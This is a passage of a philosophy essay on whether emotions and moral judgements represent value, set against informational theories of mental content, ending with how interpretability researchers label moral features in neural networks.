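Valence is clearly informative about behaviour. Someone who enjoys the taste of Marmite will usually take another bite, and someone who smells rotten fish will usually move away. Martínez and Barlassina also need to show that valence is less informative about the world than about behaviour. Their main evidence is a 1976 study by G. D. Mower of how pleasant people find hot and cold stimuli. Cold felt pleasant to people who were too hot and unpleasant to people who were too cold. A rating of "pleasant" therefore gives almost no information about the temperature of the stimulus or of the body.

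An evaluativist can reply that pleasantness represents the *combination* of temperatures as good. Martínez and Barlassina answer that this combination is a disjunction, a cold body with a hot stimulus or a hot body with a cold one, and that the mind generally represents unified things rather than disjunctions. The content "More of this!", by contrast, is unified. But both combinations bring the body back towards its normal temperature, which is a unified property and would explain why both feel pleasant.

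Suppose that a woman's body is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, and that her bath is equally likely to be hot or cold, whatever the state of her body. She finds the bath pleasant when one is hot and the other cold, and she stays in if and only if it is pleasant. If we learn that she finds it pleasant, we gain no information about the water, since the chance that it is hot is still one half, and for the same reason we gain none about her body. But we do learn that she will stay in, which is one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. On the asymmetry principle, this makes the pleasantness a command.

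However, we have also learned that the water will bring her body closer to its normal temperature, which is one bit too. If that is the relevant fact about the world, the pleasantness carries as much information about the world as about behaviour, so it has both kinds of content. More generally, if some set of facts completely determines whether an experience is pleasant, its pleasantness cannot carry more information about behaviour than about those facts. Martínez and Barlassina therefore need a reason not to count such a set as "the world".

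A woman choosing between an apple and a glass of water imagines having each and picks whichever seems more pleasant. If she is hungry, the apple might score 5 and the water 1, and if she is thirsty, the apple might score −1 and the water 10. In the standard models, these scores determine what she does, but they depend on much more than the apple and the water, including how averse she is to risk and how heavily she discounts future rewards. We can infer little about how good the apple is from her choosing it, since the water might have looked even worse. Neuroscientists call these scores "values", which Carruthers takes to support evaluativism. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "value" here is a technical measure of preference, as in decision theory, and that theorists disagree about whether a preference is an evaluation.

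The evidence from learning is similar. When someone enjoys a fruit less than she expected, evaluativists will say that she lowers the value she has stored for it, and imperativists will say that she weakens a stored command. Martínez and Barlassina cite a model by Juechems and Summerfield in which an action is pleasant if it brings a person closer to her goals and unpleasant if it takes her further away. People tend to do what they expect to bring them closer, so valence in this model predicts behaviour well. It carries little information about the fruit, but it does indicate whether the person is making progress towards her goals. An evaluativist could treat this progress as the content of valence, though it is neither the adaptive value Carruthers has in mind nor Moore's goodness.

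### Carruthers's objections and the replies

Carruthers thinks that imperative content is unnecessary. If valence carries information about adaptive value, we can explain its role in decisions and learning without mentioning commands, so imperativists should claim at most that valence is a pushmi-pullyu representation. The bath example supports him to this extent, because the pleasantness carried as much information about what was good for the woman's body as about what she would do.

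He also argues that imperativism makes false predictions about the brain. If valence consisted of commands, we would expect it to involve areas that plan movements or maintain goals, such as premotor cortex and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Valence instead involves orbitofrontal cortex and several structures connected with it. Martínez and Barlassina reply that "Less of this!" is not an instruction to move in any particular way, because it leaves open how to obey. It is not a goal or intention either, since an exhausted marathon runner can feel awful and still intend to finish.

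This reply weakens the argument from the brain, but if people often override the commands, then valence is less informative about what they will do. We can't infer from the runner's misery that she will stop. Martínez and Barlassina can say that her misery still makes her more likely to stop, and that they only need valence to be *more* informative about behaviour than about the world. But then it matters even more which facts about the world count.

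Carruthers also objects that people stare at gruesome accidents, although the sight is very unpleasant. If the unpleasantness had the content "Less of this experience!", we would expect them to look away. Evaluativists can say that bad things attract attention because it is useful to know about them. An imperativist could avoid the problem by directing the command at the accident instead of the experience, since doing something about a thing may require looking at it. For example, someone who wants a wasp out of her kitchen keeps her eye on it. But Carruthers thinks commands about the world belong to a different part of an emotion from its unpleasantness. The sight of a bear directly produces an urge to run, without going through the unpleasantness of fear, so he thinks the urge and the unpleasantness are separate.

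Martínez and Barlassina think only a command can explain why pleasure motivates us. They argue that if the pleasure of drinking coffee merely indicated something about the coffee, a person would need a further desire before she drank more. Carruthers accepts that, on his view, valence motivates people indirectly, through the decisions it influences. Both sides agree that when someone has a decision to make, valence affects what she does by affecting what she decides, so this argument favours neither side much.

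### Deonna and Teroni on emotions as attitudes

Someone can deny that emotions represent value without treating them as commands. Deonna and Teroni's *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* (2014) distinguishes what a mental state represents from the attitude a person takes towards it. If Mary believes that the weather is nice and Jean wants it to be nice, their states have the same content but involve different attitudes. Similarly, if a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, they take different attitudes towards the same remark. On the more common "content view", Maria's amusement represents the remark as funny and Michelle's irritation represents it as offensive.

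On the attitude view, a man's fear of a dog represents the dog but not its dangerousness. Deonna and Teroni explain the role of danger by comparing fear with belief. The belief that John speaks Swahili is correct only if it is true that he does. But the person believes only that John speaks Swahili, not that this is true. Truth is a standard for the belief because it is a belief. In the same way, they think that fear, because of the kind of attitude it is, is correct only if its object is dangerous.

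On one version of this view, emotions are felt bodily attitudes. A frightened man feels his body preparing to flee, freeze or attack, and this readiness is correct only if there is a danger. Anger is a felt readiness to retaliate, which is correct only if there has been an offence. A baby or an animal can therefore be afraid without having a concept of danger. The view also explains why people can fear things that nobody could perceive, such as a stock market crash, since an emotion gets its object from another state, such as a belief or a memory, and adds only the attitude.

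Rossi and Tappolet, in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?* (2018), object that the attitude view needs an account of correctness. If a correct emotion is one that corresponds to the facts, fear seems to represent danger after all. If it is one that a person ought or has reason to have, it is unclear why danger in particular determines when fear is correct. One might answer that people fear things because they are already aware of them as dangerous, a view that Mueller (2021) discusses. But that earlier awareness would have evaluative content, and we would need to explain how it got that content.

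The attitude view may appeal to a non-naturalist because guilt could be correct only if an act was wrong, even though nothing in the guilty person's mind represents wrongness. But she would still need to explain why the standard for guilt is wrongness and not a natural property such as having harmed someone. A readiness to make amends seems to suit both wrongness and harm. Enoch asked a parallel question about the word "good".

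### Grzankowski's test

The attitude view and the content view do not obviously differ. On the content view, a frightened man represents the dog as dangerous, while on the attitude view he represents it in a danger-like way, much as one might kick a ball gently. Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, thinks that the views do differ but that the usual arguments do not show which is right.

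Defenders of the attitude view point out that a woman who wants a big piece of cake gets what she wants if she gets the cake, whether or not that is good, so goodness is not part of what she wants. But a content theorist can agree and say that wanting the cake *consists in* representing having it as good. Content theorists point out that it is a mistake to love a vicious dog, and conclude that love represents its object as lovable. But it is also a mistake to go out without an umbrella in the rain, and carrying an umbrella does not represent anything as prudent.

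Grzankowski proposes to settle the question by experiment. A gear in a watch moves with the minute hand, was designed to do so, and can come loose, but it does not represent the hand's position. He contrasts it with the desert ant, which keeps track of its distance and direction from its nest and uses this to walk straight home. If the nest is not where the ant expects it, the ant searches in widening loops until it finds the entrance, without stopping at a white pebble or a leaf. The nest cannot explain why the search begins, since it is somewhere else, so the ant seems to have an internal stand-in for home.

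The content view therefore predicts that people have stand-ins for values such as danger. These would be available even when nothing dangerous is present, and processes other than fear could use them. Grzankowski says that on the attitude view, fear is a disposition or operation that acts on the representation of the dog, and there is no such stand-in for other processes to use. Psychologists have answered similar questions about vision. In one study, interfering with people's information about where shapes were also made them lose track of which colours went with which orientations. This suggests that the visual system ties colour and orientation to location but not directly to each other.

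Grzankowski does not report any such experiment on emotions, and he expects one to be difficult to devise. Even if psychologists found a stand-in, they would need to know what it stood for, which might be danger or just large, growling animals. The ant's stand-in seems to stand for home partly because the ant stops searching when it gets there. If wrongness is causally inert, it could not end a search in this way, though its grounds might. Grzankowski grants for the sake of argument that a mind could represent value, and asks only whether emotions do.

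### What colour perception has that emotions may lack

Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones (2015), in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, put the burden of proof on those who think that emotions represent values. The paper discusses bacteria with internal structures that line up with the earth's magnetic field, which leads them down to the oxygen-poor water they need. This mechanism explains every movement the bacteria make, and the explanation is the same whether we say that the structures represent magnetic north, oxygen-poor water or safety. Schroeter and colleagues conclude that we should credit a state with content only if the content helps to explain something.

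They think that the defender of evaluative content has to show three things: that an emotion contains some internal state that carries its content, that this state can be accurate or mistaken whatever outsiders take it to mean, and that what it represents is a value. We can see what this would involve by considering how someone might show the same for colour:

1. A person who sees a fire engine and hears its siren perceives one thing that is both red and loud. To explain how the mind matches the colour with the sound, we seem to need an internal state for each.
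2. The light that reaches her eye from the engine changes between noon and dusk, but her visual system still treats the engine as the same colour. It separates how the engine is from how the light happens to strike her eye, so it can also get the engine's colour wrong.
3. She sees a particular shade of red. Since that shade is one way of being red, her experience can directly support the judgement that the engine is red.

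Some philosophers dispute even this much about vision, but the case for emotions is weaker at each step. We may not need a separate internal state for offensiveness to explain how an insult makes someone angry. Emotions also seem to lack anything like colour constancy. A fire engine looks red to people in very different moods, but the same bath feels pleasant to someone chilled and unpleasant to someone overheated. An evaluativist can answer that pleasantness tracks whether the bath helps the body, which is constant across these cases. She would then have to show that this content explains something the mechanism linking the two temperatures with behaviour does not.

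The third step is difficult because emotions respond to superficial features. A raised voice may be enough to make a man angry, but whether a remark is really offensive depends on what the speaker meant, among other things. A raised voice is not a way of being offensive in the sense that crimson is a way of being red. Schroeter and colleagues also doubt accounts that derive content from evolutionary history, for much the same reason as Pietroski. If a child who prefers ice cream to broccoli perceived the ice cream as nutritious, and not just as sweet, we would expect her to reject artificial sweeteners. The same objection applies to the view that pleasure represents adaptive value.

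They conclude that evaluative content is hard to defend, not that emotions lack it. Their standard is also a problem for imperativists. Crediting the bacteria with the command "Swim down!" explains no more than crediting them with the information that it is safe down there. If a mechanism fully explains how pain changes behaviour, the command is as unnecessary to the explanation as the description. The standard is less of a problem for Deonna and Teroni, because they add no content to the representation of the dog.

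### Judging that something is wrong

Even if no feeling or emotion represents value, some other state might. Deonna and Teroni themselves argue that fear is not a judgement because someone can judge that it is dangerous to live in Tokyo without being afraid of living there. The content of that judgement seems to include danger. Likewise, the woman who enjoys her revenge but thinks it is bad has a thought about badness that her pleasure does not explain. Carruthers says valence leads people to judge that things are good or bad, and thinks imperativists can accept this too. But if valence is only a command, it is unclear what the resulting judgement is about.

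Denying that emotions represent value makes evaluative judgements harder to explain. Many philosophers hope that the word "offensive" gets its reference from anger, much as "red" may get its reference from the experience of seeing red things. Schroeter and colleagues point out that if anger does not represent offensiveness, it cannot pass that content on to the word. They allow that anger can still be evidence that a remark was offensive, because anger and offensiveness often occur together. But a person can use this evidence only if she can already think about offensiveness.

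Judgements of wrongness may be commands too. Bergman's comparison of moral judgements with desires suggests this, as does the directive "Stop it!" that Sinclair includes in their content. But Martínez and Barlassina's two principles give the idea little support. When a historian judges that a medieval massacre was wrong, we can infer almost nothing from her judgement about what she will do next. Her judgement is also far removed from sensory input, but Martínez and Barlassina note that this is true of many abstract beliefs, which are still descriptions.

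People also use "wrong" without telling anyone to do or stop anything. Someone who has no opinion about whether it was wrong for a man to read his sister's diary can still think that if it was wrong, he owes her an apology. If she later decides that it was wrong, she can infer that he owes his sister an apology. The inference is valid only if "wrong" means the same in both thoughts, but a command cannot follow "if". Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem. Those who think that moral judgements express attitudes have proposed solutions, but these are theories of what judgements mean, and neither imperativism about valence nor the attitude view of emotions includes such a theory.

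## Can information single out value from the facts that ground it?

A historian who judges that a medieval massacre was wrong seems to be describing it, so something has to make her judgement a judgement about wrongness. If wrongness is causally inert, it cannot do so by affecting her. Informational theories do not require such an effect, and because value supervenes on other facts, a mental state can make even an inert evaluative property certain or more probable. The difficulty is that any state that carries information about an act's value also seems to carry the same information about the facts that ground it.

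### From the grounds to the value

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines information in terms of probability. Let r be a signal and k what its receiver already knows. Then r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty.

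The definition does not mention causes, but Dretske requires a connection that is more than accidental. In his example, the thermometer in his room carries information about the temperature there but not about the temperature in another room that happens to be equally warm, because the reading does not depend on the other room's temperature.

Suppose a woman reads a detailed and completely reliable report of a fraud. Let V be the wrongness of the fraud, and let N be its full grounds, meaning all the ordinary facts that together guarantee its wrongness, including the absence of anything that would excuse it. If the report r guarantees N, it also carries the information that V:

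1. Given r and k, the probability of N is 1.
2. N necessitates V, so V is present in every possible case in which N is present. V therefore cannot be less probable than N.
3. So the probability of V, given r and k, is also 1.
4. Given k alone, the probability of V was less than 1, because for all she knew nobody had done anything wrong.

Dretske accepts the general principle behind step 2. He says that if nothing can be F without being G, any signal that carries the information that s is F also carries the information that s is G. For example, a signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and we do not need to find a separate effect of its being a rectangle. The derivation makes McBrayer's appeal to supervenience more precise by showing how an inert property can be non-accidentally connected to a signal.

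In Dretske's sense of "cause", this information could even cause the woman to believe that the fraud was wrong. Suppose a friend has agreed to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. According to Dretske, the information that he has arrived causes a belief if the pattern of knocks that carries the information causes the belief. The words in the report carry the information that the fraud was wrong, so if they cause her to believe it, the information does too, even though the wrongness itself causes nothing.

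However, the derivation does need the full grounds. A lie told to save a life may not be wrong, so a signal that guarantees only that someone lied does not guarantee that she did wrong. If one lie in a hundred is innocent, the probability that the lie was wrong is 0.99, and on Dretske's definition the signal does not carry the information that it was wrong. Dretske does let us ignore some possibilities, since a voltmeter still carries information even though its spring could have broken. But people have to tell innocent lies from wrong ones, so it would be hard to treat innocent lies as part of a fixed background.

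### Necessary truths

The derivation relies only on the fact that V cannot be absent when N is present. A necessary truth cannot be false, so the same reasoning gives it a probability of 1 whatever the signal is. Dretske discusses this problem in *Epistemology and Information*, using the example that 3 is the cube root of 27. This truth generates no information because it rules out no alternatives, so any signal, even the word of an unreliable speaker, carries all the information anyone needs to know it.

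Strictly, Dretske's definition prevents a signal from carrying the information that 3 is the cube root of 27, because this was certain without the signal. But that restriction is easy to get round. A signal that carries the information that a man lied also carries the information that he lied *and* 3 is the cube root of 27, since the conjunction was uncertain before the signal and is certain given it.

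This matters for value because, if N necessitates V, the principle that connects the grounds with the value, that any act with the features in N is wrong, is also a necessary truth. Faraci and Crow asked how anyone could learn such bridge principles. The derivation avoids their question only by giving every true bridge principle a probability of 1 before anyone has learned anything. The report of the fraud therefore carries the information that the fraud was wrong even if its reader has no moral sense, or if nobody reads it.

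Dretske describes three ways of dealing with necessary truths:

- **Subjective probability.** We could treat probability as a person's confidence or willingness to bet. Bubba's word would then carry information about cube roots only for someone willing to trust him. Applied to value, this would make the information in a signal depend on someone's moral opinions. A theory of content could not use it to explain how people come to have moral opinions.
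- **General reliability.** We could judge Bubba by everything he might say on any topic, and not just by what he says about cube roots. This is more useful for value, since a person who calls everything wrong would no longer count as informative about the acts that are. But someone could be reliable across every kind of act by responding only to their grounds.
- **Contingent facts only.** Dretske himself restricted his theory to facts that could have been otherwise. That a particular man did wrong is such a fact, since he might have told the truth. The derivation therefore survives, but the theory has nothing to say about how anyone knows the principle on which it relies.

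### A feature that responds to lies and thefts

Few signals make anything certain. In *Probability and information*, Suppes thinks Dretske was mistaken to require that a signal give a fact a probability of 1 in order to carry the information that it holds. Dretske has three reasons for this requirement. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a man is tall and the information that he is rich, each with a probability of 0.91, without carrying the information that he is both. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even if every link passed it on. And information would no longer be enough for knowledge, since nobody can know that a ball is red just because it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. These results might be acceptable in a theory of content, which could then use a measure of information that comes in degrees.

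Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures the information a signal transmits as the information generated at the source minus the *equivocation*, which is the average uncertainty about the source that remains after we receive the signal. In Dretske's example, eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the loser's name. The draw generates 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. A reliable memo transmits all 3. If the messenger loses the memo and writes down a name at random, the equivocation is also 3 bits and the memo transmits nothing, even if he happens to write the right name.

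Now suppose that a neural network reads about a lie, a theft, a gift or a greeting, that each is equally likely, and that the lie and the theft are both wrong. One of its features fires with a probability of 0.9 on the lie or the theft, and 0.1 on the gift or the greeting. Half of the acts are wrong, so whether an act is wrong generates one bit. If the feature fires, the probability that the act is wrong is 0.9, and if it does not fire, the probability is 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases:

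−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

The feature therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about wrongness.

The feature carries much less information about lying. A quarter of the acts are lies, so the initial uncertainty about whether an act is a lie is 0.8113 bits. When the feature fires, the probability of a lie is 0.45, because the act is just as likely to be a theft. When it does not fire, the probability is 0.05. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6396 bits, so the feature carries 0.172 bits about lying. The figure for theft is the same. The feature therefore carries about three times as much information about wrongness as about either of its grounds.

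This seems to support the view that the feature represents wrongness. But the feature also carries exactly 0.531 bits about whether the act is *a lie or a theft*, because the wrong acts in this sample are the lies and thefts. We can try to distinguish the two by adding beatings, which are wrong but neither lies nor thefts. Suppose all five kinds of act are equally likely and the feature fires on a beating with probability only 0.1. The table gives the information the feature then carries, in bits.

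| Property of the act | Four kinds of act | With beatings added |
|---|---|---|
| Being wrong | 0.531 | 0.225 |
| Being a lie | 0.172 | 0.183 |
| Being a lie or a theft | 0.531 | 0.512 |
| Being a lie, a theft or a beating | 0.531 | 0.225 |

The feature now carries more information about being a lie or a theft than about being wrong. If it had fired on beatings with a probability of 0.9, it would have carried more information about being wrong. Information can therefore distinguish wrongness from an incomplete list of its grounds. But the last row always matches the first, because adding beatings to the list makes it complete again. In general, if a list includes the full grounds of every possible wrong act, an act is on the list exactly when it is wrong. Every probability involving wrongness then equals the corresponding probability involving the list, so no calculation from probabilities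 could separate the two.

### Dretske's rule for nested information

Dretske denied that a state represents everything it carries information about. A sound that carries the information that the doorbell is ringing usually also carries the information that someone is pressing the button, but a person can believe the first without believing the second. He calls one piece of information *nested* in another if the other carries it. As Cohen explains, Dretske proposed that the content of a signal is the piece of information that is not nested in any other piece the signal carries. The pressing of the button is nested in the ringing of the bell, so the content of the sound is that the bell is ringing.

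This rule counts against treating value as what a state represents. Suppose a state carries the information that an act is an unexcused lie. The information that the act is wrong is nested in this information, but the reverse is not true, since a wrong act may be a theft instead. By this rule, then, the state represents the act as an unexcused lie rather than as wrong. The rule selects the most specific information, and the full grounds of an act's value are always at least as specific as the value itself.

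A state that responded equally to every kind of wrong act would not carry information about any particular ground. It would carry the information that the act is wrong and that it is on the complete list of kinds of wrong act, and each of these is nested in the other. Cohen points out that when two properties necessarily go together, Dretske's rule prevents either from being the content. So if the state is specific, its content is the ground rather than wrongness, and if it is general, its content is neither wrongness nor being on the list.

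Dretske also narrows down content by looking at what a person has learned to respond to. All water contains oxygen, so every sample a child learns to call "water" carries information about oxygen. It does not follow that she has learned the concept of oxygen, because we can show her rust, which contains oxygen, and find that she does not call it water. Similarly, we can test whether someone who learned "wrong" from lies and thefts also applies it to beatings. This is the same kind of test as adding beatings to the table, and it has the same limit. No act is wrong but missing from the complete list, so no example could show whether she is responding to wrongness or to being on the list.

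The same problem arises for contents other than value. In the discussion under Gualtiero Piccinini's post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan objects that a mental state that carries information about cows also carries information about undetached cow parts, since there cannot be one without the other. Another contributor replies that the natural explanation of why evolution favoured a system with such states mentions whole objects and not their undetached parts. If so, we can decide between the two contents by asking what explains the system's success.

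### Shea on explaining success

Shea (2018) develops a detailed theory of this kind in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. It applies to systems that reliably bring about some outcome in varied circumstances, where evolution, learning or a contribution to survival has established that outcome. Shea calls bringing about the outcome the system's task. A component of the system represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps to explain, in an "unmediated" way, how the system performs the task.

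Shea illustrates this with a machine that moves along a workbench until it reaches a power source, where it recharges. One component correlates with the location of the power source, and this correlation directly explains how the machine gets there. If a lamp lights the bench from one side, the component also correlates with the light's brightness there. But that correlation explains the machine's success only if we add that brightness varies with position, so its role is mediated and the component does not represent brightness.

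Shea admits that the component's content is still somewhat indeterminate. It might be the location of a power source or the location of *something worth reaching*, since these are always the same for this machine. A power source is worth reaching here only in the sense that recharging keeps the machine going, and that is a natural property with effects. So the indeterminacy does not help the non-naturalist, even though being worth reaching sounds like an evaluative property.

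On Shea's theory, as on Millikan's, what a state represents must figure in a causal explanation of how the behaviour became established, even if it does not cause the state. A causally inert property cannot figure in such an explanation. If adults praise a child for objecting to lies and thefts, the praise explains why she continues to object, the adults' moral beliefs explain the praise, and the wrongness of the acts adds nothing to the explanation.

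The complete list is also a poor candidate for the content. Shea considers a frog whose ancestors survived by eating three species of fly. He thinks the frog is unlikely to represent the property of belonging to one of those three species, because disjunctive properties rarely figure in causal explanations. Being a fly, or being a nutritious flying object, is a better candidate. So his theory counts against value because value is inert, and against the list because the list is disjunctive. It favours any unified natural property that the wrong acts share.

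Shea requires that a correlation hold for a single reason, so it also matters whether wrong acts are all wrong for the same reason. Suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, of a toxin in leaves. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by accident. If lies are wrong because they betray trust and thefts because they deprive people of what they need, the correlation between the network's feature and wrongness may be accidental in the same way. If both are wrong for the same reason, the correlation passes Shea's test, but that reason then rivals wrongness as a candidate for the feature's content.

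Shea offers this theory for simple systems, not for human beliefs. He thinks people can represent disjunctive and other unusual properties by combining concepts. A non-naturalist could therefore accept his account of frogs and insist that thoughts about wrongness work differently. But if GOOD is a simple concept, as Moore thought, people cannot build it by combining others.

### Whether wrong acts share a natural pattern

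Some philosophers deny that wrong acts have anything natural in common. John McDowell argued in 1981 that the things people apply an evaluative concept to may not form a group that an outsider could recognise. An anthropologist who did not share a community's moral outlook might study hundreds of acts that its members call cruel and still be unable to predict which other acts they would call cruel. Jonathan Dancy has similarly argued that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. For example, people's enjoyment of an activity usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse.

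If wrong acts share no natural pattern, information might be able to single out wrongness from the facts that ground it. Suppose a woman learns the word "wrong" from a few dozen examples and then applies it correctly to acts unlike any she has met. She cannot have learned the complete list of facts that make acts wrong, which is infinitely long and, on this view, has no natural pattern that would let her continue it. The simplest explanation may be that she has learned to recognise wrongness itself. Dretske seems to support this when he says that inputs with no physical property in common can all lead to the same belief, and that sometimes only the information they carry unites them.

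Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact about learning. They argued in 2000 that if people can classify new cases after learning from a limited number of examples, the examples must share a pattern that people can pick up. If wrong acts shared no natural pattern, nobody could learn from some of them how to classify others. The pattern would exist even if it were too complicated to state.

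Their argument is especially strong if wrongness is inert. A new act can affect the woman only through its natural features, or through words that describe them, so whatever enables her to classify it must respond to those features. McDowell could agree that some mechanism in her brain does this, but deny that the features that trigger it have any unity apart from her moral outlook. The acts would still share a natural property, the tendency to produce this response in people with her upbringing. That property is unified and has effects, and she could be tracking it. A philosopher who thinks that value depends on our responses might identify it with wrongness, but most non-naturalists would not.

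The absence of a natural pattern therefore helps non-naturalists less than it first seems to. It makes the complete list unlikely to be the content, but it does not rule out every natural rival.

### Jackson on properties that cannot come apart

Jackson thinks that being wrong and being on the complete list are the same property. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he argues from supervenience that they necessarily belong to exactly the same acts, and he thinks that properties that necessarily belong to the same things are identical. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" differ in meaning, but no triangle could fit one and not the other, and Jackson thinks that they pick out a single property. If he is right about wrongness, a state that carries information about the list also carries information about wrongness. But wrongness would then be a natural property, though perhaps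 a very complicated one.

Jackson also doubts that a further property could matter morally. It would be strange to see that an act will kill many people and save nobody, and yet think that the important reason against it is a further property that only moral words can describe. A non-naturalist can answer that the deaths are the reason, and that the act's wrongness consists in there being such reasons against it, not in a further reason of the same kind.

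Non-naturalists also deny that properties must be identical if they necessarily go together. Elliott Sober argued that they need not be, using the example of a machine that examines wire figures and lights up if a figure has three angles. Every straight-sided closed figure with three angles also has three sides, but it seems to be the angles that make the machine light up. If so, having three angles and having three sides are different properties. This argument doesn't help a non-naturalist who thinks value is inert, because it distinguishes the two properties by their effects.

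A better reply appeals to explanation. An act can be wrong *because* it is a lie told for gain, but it is not a lie told for gain because it is wrong. Nothing holds because of itself, so being wrong and being a lie told for gain must be distinct. The same seems to be true of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Neither could exist without the other, but the set exists because Socrates does. Jackson could answer that "because" here relates two descriptions of an act rather than two of its properties. But if the non-naturalist is right, value is distinct from even the complete list of its grounds.

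Distinguishing value from the facts that explain it would save non-naturalism from Jackson's argument, but it would not help an informational theory, because the difference between what explains and what is explained does not alter any probability. A theory that used this difference to fix content would have to add something to information, as reference magnetism does when it appeals to the special status of certain properties. Fodor tried to add something with asymmetric dependence, but that cannot separate properties that necessarily go together either.

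### The comparison with number

Moore compared goodness with the number two, and many philosophers think that numbers are also causally inert. Yet psychologists widely believe that people and animals have a "number sense", which lets them judge roughly how many things there are without counting. In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, Clarke and Beck defend the view that this sense represents numbers. If their defence succeeds, a similar one might work for value.

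They first explain how anyone could perceive something abstract. When a man sees a red apple, he attributes redness to the apple rather than seeing redness as a separate object. Likewise, someone using the number sense attributes being seven in number to some apples rather than perceiving the number seven as an object. A non-naturalist can say the same about wrongness, since nobody thinks that someone who sees the hoodlums burning the cat sees wrongness on its own.

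The main objection to the number sense is that it might respond only to other quantities. An array with more dots usually has a larger total area, smaller dots or less space between them. Clarke and Beck answer with several experiments:

- Xu and Spelke showed six-month-old infants arrays of eight dots until they lost interest. The infants looked with new interest at sixteen dots but not at twelve, although the experimenters had controlled for brightness, density and the size of the dots.
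- Izard and colleagues found that newborns could match the number of things they saw with the number of sounds they had heard. Sounds have no area or density that the newborns could have used instead.
- When experimenters joined pairs of dots with thin lines, adults judged that there were fewer things. A tiny gap in each line greatly reduced this effect, although it hardly changed the total area.

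No single quantity explains all these results. Critics suggest that people switch between several, but Clarke and Beck reply that this gives a different explanation for each experiment. They compare number with depth. The visual system works out distance from many cues, including differences between the two eyes' images and the way things shift as we move. We still say it represents depth and not a collection of cues, because this gives one explanation of judgements that rely on different cues at different times. Similarly, a non-naturalist could say that wrongness unifies a person's responses to lies, thefts and beatings.

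The thin lines also show that the number sense is sensitive to an essential feature of number, which Clarke and Beck call its "second-order character". We can weigh the contents of a cupboard without deciding whether to count shoes or pairs of shoes, but we can't say how many things are in it until we decide. Joining the dots changes what counts as one thing, and people's judgements change accordingly. There may be a parallel for value. If a woman hears that someone lied about his money, she may disapprove, but she will probably stop if she hears that he was playing poker. Like wrongness itself, her response depends on whether anything defeats the case against the lie.

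Clarke and Beck do not think a state must be sensitive to every essential property of what it represents. People thought about water long before they knew about hydrogen and oxygen. A non-naturalist can use this point too, because it means the woman could be thinking about wrongness without being able to detect that it is non-natural.

However, none of these arguments rules out a complete list. Every possible arrangement of seven things has a natural description, and joining all these descriptions with "or" gives a property that necessarily accompanies being seven in number. The cues in the experiments are like lying and stealing, in that experimenters can vary them while keeping the number fixed, but they could not do this with the complete list. So the case for number needs a further step, and this is where it differs from the case for value.

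Clarke and Beck admit that they have no naturalistic theory of content to supply this step, and they do not think Shea's is precise enough. They propose instead that we prefer contents that science already gives us reason to believe in. Biologists explain what animals need and do using numbers, not "numerosities", the poorly defined substitutes that some psychologists prefer. Shea's related reason is that if an animal gets more food by choosing the larger of two collections, the number of things in each helps explain why it learned to choose as it does.

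Both reasons favour number because facts about how many things there are help to explain events, even if the number seven has no effects. If seven guests arrive at a table with six chairs, someone has to stand. Non-naturalists who think value is inert deny that the goodness or wrongness of anything explains events in this way, or that scientists study such properties. The last step of Clarke and Beck's defence therefore counts against non-natural value.

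Some critics reject that step even for number. *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021) argues that we could explain just as much by supposing that people perceive multitudes of objects and not numbers. This resembles the suggestion that the woman who hears about the lie represents only the grounding facts. Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, objects to the preference for scientific contents. Brown points out that many representations do not straightforwardly refer to anything scientists believe in, and concludes that the evidence about the number sense is compatible with many contents besides number.

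If Brown is right, non-naturalists can say that people represent value without first showing that value belongs in a scientific account of the world. But the same argument also allows that people represent the list of grounds, or any number of other things, and it gives no reason to choose value over these.

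## What the theories say about features of neural networks

The network feature that responds to lies and thefts is imaginary, but researchers have reported many real features with labels such as "care", "fairness" and "terrified". Each label is a claim about the feature's content. To assess that claim, we need to know how researchers chose the label and which facts about the network are needed to apply a theory of content.

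### Three ways to find a feature

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It splits the text into short pieces, or tokens, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the activity for a token is a long list of numbers. A direction in this activity is a weighted combination of these numbers.

The most direct way to label a unit is to run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages that activate the unit most, and describe what they have in common. Some units seem hard to label this way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. On the simple causal theory, this unit would represent anything that is either one. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same units for unrelated things when they have more things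 to represent than units. They therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Cammarata now thinks that this conclusion was mostly wrong and that we can understand most units as they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose units by what activates them and what they add to the output. These units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

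The second method is to train a classifier on the network's activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses classifiers trained to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, with a separate classifier for each of six kinds of moral concern at each of 16 layers, or 96 for each model. Each classifier multiplies 2,048 numbers from the network's activity by weights and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, which gets the label. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that it is not obvious what we can infer when a classifier succeeds. Its success shows that the activity differs between the two sets of sentences, but the network might not use that difference.

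The third method, steering, addresses this. Researchers add a multiple of a direction to the network's activity while it processes a text, and see how the output changes.

### Moral directions in 14 models

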